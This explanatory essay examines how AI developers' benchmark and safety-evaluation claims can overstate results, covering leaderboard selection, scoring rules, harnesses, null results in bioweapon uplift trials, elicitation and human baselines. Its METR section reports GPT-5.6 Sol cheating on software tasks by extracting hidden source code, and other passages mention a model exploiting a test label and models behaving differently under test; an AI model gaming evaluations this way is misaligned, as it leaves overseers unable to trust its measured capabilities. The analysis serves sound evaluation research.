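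However, Arena still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version partway through. A later copy of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that some developers test more versions than others and that only a released model gets a public ranking, so readers still can't tell whether a score is the best of two or the best of 27. New votes remove the bias completely only if Arena discards the earlier ones, and its policy doesn't specify whether it will. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the inflation remains.

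### How many hidden versions could a lead survive?

An outsider who wants to correct a published score for private testing needs to know how many versions the developer tried and how strongly their scores were correlated. Usually only the developer knows this. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden versions there could have been before the published lead stopped being good evidence.

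They start from a developer that privately scores k versions and submits the best, which then leads a fixed rival by a margin M. They suppose that none of the k versions is truly better than the rival. A large lead is then most likely if all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen assume this worst case. With scores scaled to have a standard error of 1, the chance of a lead greater than m is

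P(M > m) = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ<sub>w</sub>) )<sup>k</sup> ]

ρ<sub>w</sub> is the correlation between the scores of any two of the developer's versions, and G is the luck, relative to the rival, that all the versions share. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. For a given G, the Φ term is the chance that one version's lead stays below m. Raising it to the kth power gives the chance that all k leads stay below m, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds m. E means averaging that chance over G, which has a variance of 1 + ρ<sub>w</sub> − 2ρ<sub>b</sub>, where ρ<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's.

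For each value of ρ<sub>w</sub>, the analyst then finds the largest k at which the chance of a lead as big as the published one is no more than 5%. Plotting these values of k against ρ<sub>w</sub> gives the *sensitivity curve*. For example, the top model on the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would still meet the 5% limit with 13 to 17 hidden versions if their correlations were at least 0.42 to 0.56. With 27 hidden versions, it would meet the limit only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.689. Allowing for error in the other estimated inputs raises that minimum to 0.849.

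Using a rival correlation of 0.5, Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated versions raise the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on ρ<sub>w</sub>. The lead must then be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single version. The single-version figure is lower than the 1.96 used earlier because the test is for a difference in one direction only.

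The right correlation is hard to measure even when the versions are available. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 1,319 arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Across all the items pooled, the correlation between variants was 0.90. But the leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and most of the chance error in that average comes from GSM8K, where the variants were much less correlated. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46. For 27 versions, using 0.90 would give an expected inflation of about 0.6 standard errors, when the correct figure was 1.5. But treating each MMLU subject as a block of related questions raised the correlation between the average scores to 0.92.

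Yang and Chen also audited the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results for 395 models on 28,659 items from six benchmarks. They examined the 394 claims that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. Even before any correction for selection, 391 of these claims lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, far too small to show that one model is better than another.

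This result is partly expected, because neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores. The leaderboard may still separate models that are far apart. But a developer whose model moves up one place usually has no evidence that it is better than the one it passed. Correcting for hidden versions matters only for the few leads large enough to pass an ordinary statistical test.

Of the three leads that did, two failed once Yang and Chen allowed for 27 hidden versions with correlations of at least 0.56. Their formula did not work for the third because the model's scores were too similar to its rival's. That lead passed the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of versions and works for any correlation. On the leaderboard's second edition, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every form of the test.

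The method assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve and that the developer fixed its set of versions in advance, so it does not cover a developer that builds new versions in response to earlier scores. The audit also treats items as independent, and outsiders cannot check the minimum correlation. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen do not claim that anyone on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested hidden versions. A lead that fails the test may still be real, but the data are too weak to establish it.

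### Several attempts, one score

A developer with only one version of a model can still choose how to score repeated attempts. Suppose the model makes five independent attempts at each item, with a 30% chance of solving it each time. The chance that all five fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so the model solves about 83% of items at least once. Evaluators often call this measure pass@5.

*Best-of-N* means that the model produces N answers and a selector, such as a second model, submits one of them. *Majority voting* means submitting the most common answer. The same model can get very different scores under these rules:

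| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% |
| Any of five attempts is correct | 83% |
| Best of five, if the selector picks a correct answer 80% of the time when there is one | 67% |
| Majority vote of five, if all wrong attempts give the same answer | 16% |
| Majority vote of five, if all wrong attempts give different answers | at least 47% |

The appropriate rule depends on the use. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, so success in any of several attempts is a fair measure of the risk of attack. Someone who asks for medical advice and can't check the answer needs the single-attempt figure. Reporting the best of several complete runs is harder to defend. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 500 items, luck alone will put the best of five runs about 2 percentage points above the average run.

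Real attempts are seldom independent. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 96% within four. Presumably it failed some tasks nearly every time. Readers therefore cannot work out the score for several attempts from the single-attempt score alone, or the reverse.

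OpenAI reported one-attempt and four-attempt scores for both models, so readers can compare the models under the same conditions. Astra leads by 32 points on one attempt and by about 30 on four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would have inflated the lead to 43 points.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 article by Chan, describes an earlier uneven comparison of this kind. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when it reasoned step by step before answering, but compared this with scores that rival models had achieved without that technique. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested in the same way as the others, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the technique but did not make clear that the other models had not used it.

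The same article criticises Anthropic for comparing Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although OpenAI had released better versions since. Chan thinks using the published scores was not unreasonable. Developers know their own model's best settings well but often struggle to find the right figure for a rival's model, so even careful developers can end up with a comparison that favours them.

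### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and the software condenses long conversations.

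Both scores are defensible because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all developers' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. But no error bar on either score would show the 37-point difference between harnesses. Even with its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

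ARC Prize published the score and cost for six reasoning settings in each harness, explained why it used both, and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch post and said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In a footnote, OpenAI says it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but it does not give the 62.7%.

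OpenAI's results table set the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like lead over Sol was 55 points, not 92, though that is still large. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the effect of the same two features on Sol. According to TNW, Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

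The 99.9% score also involved a smaller selection effect. OpenAI notes under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. In the Provider Adapter, the six settings averaged 98.3%. The highest reasoning setting scored 98.6%, the same figure TNW found in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch. The 99.9% came from a lower setting that happened to do better.

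The press quoted these numbers with varying care. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gave both results on launch day, and Willison quoted the 99.9% along with the lower figure. But the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and TNW admits its launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harness.

TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in the post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for developers rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. But Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said scores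 often shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings are still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company corrected a figure or reran the test to get a better one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts at software tasks (METR, 2026). The estimates differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

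| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model that cheats has not done the task, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. The model might have succeeded honestly if it had not found the loophole, which supports discarding the attempt. But discarding attempts isn't neutral, since it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempt as a success is the hardest to justify, though it does show how far the model got by any means.

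The interval around 11.3 hours excludes both other estimates because it covers only the chance error under one scoring rule. Without inventing any data, a developer could have published "71 hours" with a correctly calculated interval if it wanted an impressive number, or "11.3 hours" if it wanted a reassuring one.

METR avoided this problem by publishing all three estimates, identifying its standard rule and stating that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But it added that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

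Press coverage mostly kept these caveats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and called the figures barely usable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* both put the problem in their headlines. Transformer still used the 11.3-hour figure to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, though an interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to support such a fine ranking.

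## When does a reassuring result fail to show that a model is safe?

Developers often base the claim that a model is safe on a *null result*, meaning that a test found no statistically significant effect or no success at a task. For example, a model might fail every attempt to break into a test network, or novices might do no better in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. Such a result supports the claim only if the test would probably have revealed a real danger.

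Suppose 6% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and access to a model raises this to 12%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, a typical result is three successes without the model and six with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. "No significant effect" means only that chance could explain the gap, and in a trial this small, that can be true even when the model doubles the success rate.

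### Zero successes

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. A model that fails 30 times out of 30 could therefore still have a true success rate of about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures without a success, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. (The Wilson limit of 3.7% for 100 failures, given earlier, is higher than the rule's 3% because the Wilson method allows for error in both directions.)

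Tests of the hardest skills are often much smaller. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the security company Irregular gave the model seven "Elite" hacking challenges and it solved none. The 3/n estimate is inaccurate for so few challenges, but the exact calculation shows that Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of challenges like these. OpenAI did not treat the result as reassuring and placed Astra in its highest category of cybersecurity risk based on other tests.

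The rule also assumes independent attempts, so thirty failures at one task reveal little about other tasks.

### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero, and a study too small to show anything cannot reject that assumption. An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher first states the largest tolerable effect, called the margin, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data show that it is smaller. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies within the margin in both directions.

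A *non-inferiority test* checks for a difference in only one direction. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. A safety evaluator could use the same logic to show that a model does not raise novices' success by more than a set margin.

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the data. If the confidence interval extends to a 2.6-fold increase, the model looks safe with a margin of 3 but not with a margin of 2. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold-based approach to uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

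Studies of rare successes need many participants. The sample-size formula given earlier for test items also works for groups of people. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 6% to 12%, this is 7.84 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the study needs about 355 people in each group. With 77 in each group, it would have only about 25% power, meaning it would miss the doubling about three times out of four. Ruling out a doubling takes fewer people. If a model has no effect, a one-sided test with a 5% error rate needs about 195 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 6 percentage points.

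### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest trial of AI help for laboratory novices. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

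The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 people (5.2%) did so in the AI group and five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

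The trial was small for such a rare outcome because Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. At the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they put the power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise to about 12%, at 36%. (This is higher than the 25% calculated above mainly because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement.)

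After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

People could summarise this trial in very different ways:

| Summary | Do the data support it? |
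|---|---|
| The trial found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks | Yes |
| AI does not help novices in the laboratory | No. The data are compatible with a 2.6-fold increase |
| AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful | No. The estimate is post hoc, and its interval includes a decrease |
| AI significantly improves cell culture, one of the five tasks | Only among people who attended nearly all the sessions |
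| AI probably multiplies success at a typical task by less than 2.6 | Yes, for mid-2025 models, if the pooled analysis is sound |
| Models released in 2026 give novices little help | No. The trial did not include any |

The cell-culture result is the sort of secondary finding that reports of null drug trials often emphasize. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which was not quite significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). But that P value is one-sided and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. It is also the only significant difference in success rates among several comparisons. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome, so readers can see that the cell-culture result was secondary.

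The study also reports that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent trials, because the same people took part in each step, and anyone who dropped out early in a task counted against their group at every later step. The pooled analysis of progress through the steps gives a more modest probability that AI helped, between 81% and 96% depending on the task.

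Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. The trial was designed to detect a benefit, not to rule one out. Whether the conclusion is fair depends on whether a doubling of the completion rate counts as substantial, because the data on the main outcome don't exclude one. The authors are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that the low success rates limit how informative the main result is.

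The trial's other limits could have led it to overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than a real project. But participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk. The models and people's skill in using them have also changed since the summer of 2025.

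### Developers' own uplift studies

Few developers had published human uplift trials by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. On its page about this work, Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to use.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that the risk would be acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8.

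Graded plans carry more information per person than a pass or fail, so groups of this size are less hopeless than they would have been in the laboratory trial. How much they show depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic does not define. Under each of the usual meanings, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| If "±" is | Uplift for Sonnet 4 | Uplift for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation of individual scores, with nine people per group | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
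| half the width of a 95% interval | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| the standard error | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

The interval for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8 only in the first case. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 "does not meet the ASL-3 bar", the capability level that requires its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. It also disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic based its verdict on other tests as well, and did not expect further testing to change it.

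The same card describes "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low enough score lets Anthropic "confidently determine" that a model lacks a dangerous capability. To justify that confidence, the upper confidence limit on the score must be below the threshold, not just the average. The STREAM reporting standard asks developers to state such rule-out criteria.

One of the thresholds was also impossible to reach. Anthropic said that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. The alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8, corresponded to an attainable score of 70%. Opus 4 scored below it, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to the threshold to rule out danger and released the model with the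 stricter safeguards.

Every participant in the trial also made at least one critical error. If ten people used Opus 4, the exact calculation shows that up to about 26% of similar people could still avoid such errors.

### From the results to the verdict

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) that developers leave out the reasoning that connects their results to their verdicts. He points out that the models' results often look strong, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explain why those results still indicate safety or what result would change their minds.

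OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and was close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 had not already reached that point. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. AI Lab Watch calls two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. One is the uplift threshold discussed above, and the other required a model to match or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17. Anthropic described this as well below the threshold of concern, but warned that human grading made the test unreliable.

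The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the view that written tests exaggerate what a model can do for a novice in a real laboratory, because models that outperform experts on written tests made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. A low score on a written test can rule out a danger that depends on the tested skill, but a high score proves neither danger nor safety. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, AI systems now clearly exceed experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so few of these tests can still rule out such a danger.

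Anthropic answered some of the criticism in the Claude 4 card. It said that some thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, but that it had shared its complete assessment with outside testers. Withholding these details helps keep dangerous information from spreading, but other readers still can't check the verdict. Anthropic also acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker measure than real-world attempts, and said its uplift threshold was conservative for that reason.

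System cards from the second half of 2026 explain more. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives a numerical threshold for every biology test. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for "High" capability, which means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High, but noted that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. Stein-Perlman had criticised the opposite approach in the case of o3.

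The reasoning about the next level, "Critical", is weaker. This level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached it because the model fell short on four tests of biological design. On one, predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. For the other three, OpenAI says it had difficulty setting a threshold and relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

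These thresholds let readers check the comparison, but they don't show that a model scoring just below them is safe. OpenAI also lists obstacles other than design, including laboratory and operational assistance. An expert who can already design a pathogen might need help only with those, so a model that does poorly on design tests could still help that expert.

For AI research, the card still has the gap that Stein-Perlman described. Astra fixed 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text. If the score represents 32 of 41 bugs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, which would include a threshold of 80% or 85%.

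OpenAI also says that its evaluations give "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, more training or longer attempts might bring out more. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a result below the threshold shows little unless the gap is larger than anything better elicitation could add. The card doesn't estimate how much that could be. OpenAI is more careful in a change log entry on Astra's alignment tests, where it says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In August, OpenAI had also announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cybersecurity capabilities, which leaves the burden of proof on anyone claiming safety.

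Anthropic often argues that a model is safe by comparing it with another model. For example, it claims that Claude Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic adds that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Stein-Perlman objected to a similar argument in 2025 because Sonnet 4 being weaker than Opus 4 did not make it safe. The argument for Opus 5 is better because Fable 5 had been assessed as low-risk and Opus 4 had not. But any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the conclusion about Opus 5. "Not more capable" is also a non-inferiority claim, so it needs a margin for how much more capable Opus 5 could be, and enough data to show that any increase is within that margin.

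A model can also be judged not to have reached a threshold because the threshold changed. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* says that Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons had earlier covered significant help to threat actors in general, and that a revision narrowed it to replacing scarce human expertise. If so, the capability reported in June might have crossed the earlier threshold. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's policy called the change a revision while the Opus 4.8 system card called it a clarification.

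### Low scores without low risk

Confidence intervals and equivalence tests account for chance but cannot correct for weak elicitation. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task with a poor prompt, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 1%, but an attacker can look for a better prompt. More attempts with the same poor prompt only make the misleading result look more certain.

AI Lab Watch gives several examples of low scores that depended on how the model was tested. Meta reported low scores on some cybersecurity tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous skills, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests had not established it. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR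 had already obtained 0.51 from the older version, so elicitation made ten times as much difference as the change of model. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

Stein-Perlman admits picking these examples because they are bad, and says developers publish too little for a systematic check. The examples show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

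An implausibly low score can be a warning sign. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. It scored 0.0%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 30%, but picking one candidate at random each time would be right about 20% of the time. A score so far below chance probably reflects how the model approached or answered the task, and is poor evidence of what it knows about proteins. One reason OpenAI gives for retiring the test is that it found some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from a label in the test software.

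Safeguards can also lower a score. In a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold. But Astra had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted these as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Leaving those 16 out, as the non-profit SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests of Astra, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A developer that published only the raw score could have reported that the model was below the threshold, even though someone who got round the refusals would have had a model above it.

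McCaslin and colleagues warn that models can appear less dangerous than they are if developers publish results only for versions with safeguards. The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. That version does not always score highest. Anthropic found that the final versions of its Claude 4 models did better than the helpful-only ones on one virology task, and Astra scored 0.40 on a protein test while its helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which is the cautious choice when claiming that a model is safe. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

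The version tested matters especially when a developer sells one model in two forms. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. A low biology score for Fable 5.1 could show that its safeguards work, but it would not show what someone could do with Mythos 5.1, or with Fable 5.1 after bypassing the safeguards.

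## How do wording, charts and human comparisons overstate a result?

A developer can calculate a score correctly, add a proper error bar and still mislead readers with the sentence or chart that presents it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the model's launch post, reports 94.6% on a mathematics contest, 74.9% on a programming test and 46.2% on a set of hard health questions. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 puts "expert-level intelligence" in everyone's hands, a broader claim that confidence intervals on those scores can't establish.

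### From a score to a broad claim

A model that solves nearly all the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad may still lack "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning", Stanford HAI warns, because that also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. An olympiad problem has a solution that contestants can find within hours, whereas research mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking and may work on one for years without knowing whether it has an answer. A model might be able to do that too, but the evidence would have to come from mathematical research.

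Stanford HAI recommends stating the claim explicitly and then asking five questions about the evidence for it. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions.

| Kind of validity | Question | What would strengthen broad claims based on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Other kinds of reasoning |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established measure? | Comparison with other reasoning tests or real graduate exams |
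| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | More fields and open-ended questions |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the result? | Guidance that a high score does not mean general expertise |

Stanford HAI judges that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, and the claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. Stanford HAI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but their order is hard to dispute because each broader claim covers cases that GPQA does not test.

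Chan gives an example in which the broad reading was wrong. Google's PaLM models scored up to 69.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. But the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, and prompting PaLM to reason step by step often worsened its performance. Chan says people now generally consider PaLM the weaker model for most uses.

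Readers may overgeneralize a result even when a report doesn't encourage them to. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and then guessing where else it would succeed. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge where it is reliable. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. Both studies predate current models, whose abilities may be either more or less even than those of earlier models. But if people still think this way, a phrase like "expert-level" will lead them to expect success at many tasks that nobody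 tested.

### "Above human experts"

GPT-5 pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA. Stanford HAI puts the score of experts with PhDs at 65%. Whether it is fair to call the model "above human experts" depends on who the experts were and how they took the test. A chemist may know little more about astrophysics than any other educated person, so an average that includes chemists answering physics questions understates what experts can do.

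The precision of a human baseline also depends on how many people took the test. Suppose five experts average 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of their average is 4.5 points, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 77%. A model that scores 75% is therefore not clearly better than experts of this kind. Adding test items would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which five people took part.

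"Human experts" can also mean the average expert, the best one or a group working together. If five experts each have an independent 65% chance of answering any item correctly, their majority vote will be right at least 76% of the time. Real experts tend to miss the same hard items, so they would gain less from voting. Among ten experts with the same average and spread as before, the best will typically score about 80%. A model that scores 78% would beat the average expert and the group of five, but not the best of the ten.

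Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. People paid a flat fee have a reason to finish quickly, while a bonus for each correct answer encourages them to work another half an hour on a difficult item. If the experts had ten minutes per question and no reference material, and the model could run code and reason at length, part of the gap between their scores comes from those conditions.

The experts and the model should also answer the same items. For example, an expert score from the full GPQA set is the wrong comparison for a model tested on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller subset. Using the same items also lets an analyst make a paired comparison, as with two models.

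McCaslin and colleagues ask a developer that reports a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. They ask a developer without a human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and what it used instead.

The text of the GPT-5 launch post gives none of these details for its comparison with experts. OpenAI reports that on an internal test of knowledge work, covering more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". This wording counts ties in the model's favour. If GPT-5 won 30% of the comparisons, tied 20% and lost 50%, the sentence would be true even though the experts won more often. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would remove the ambiguity.

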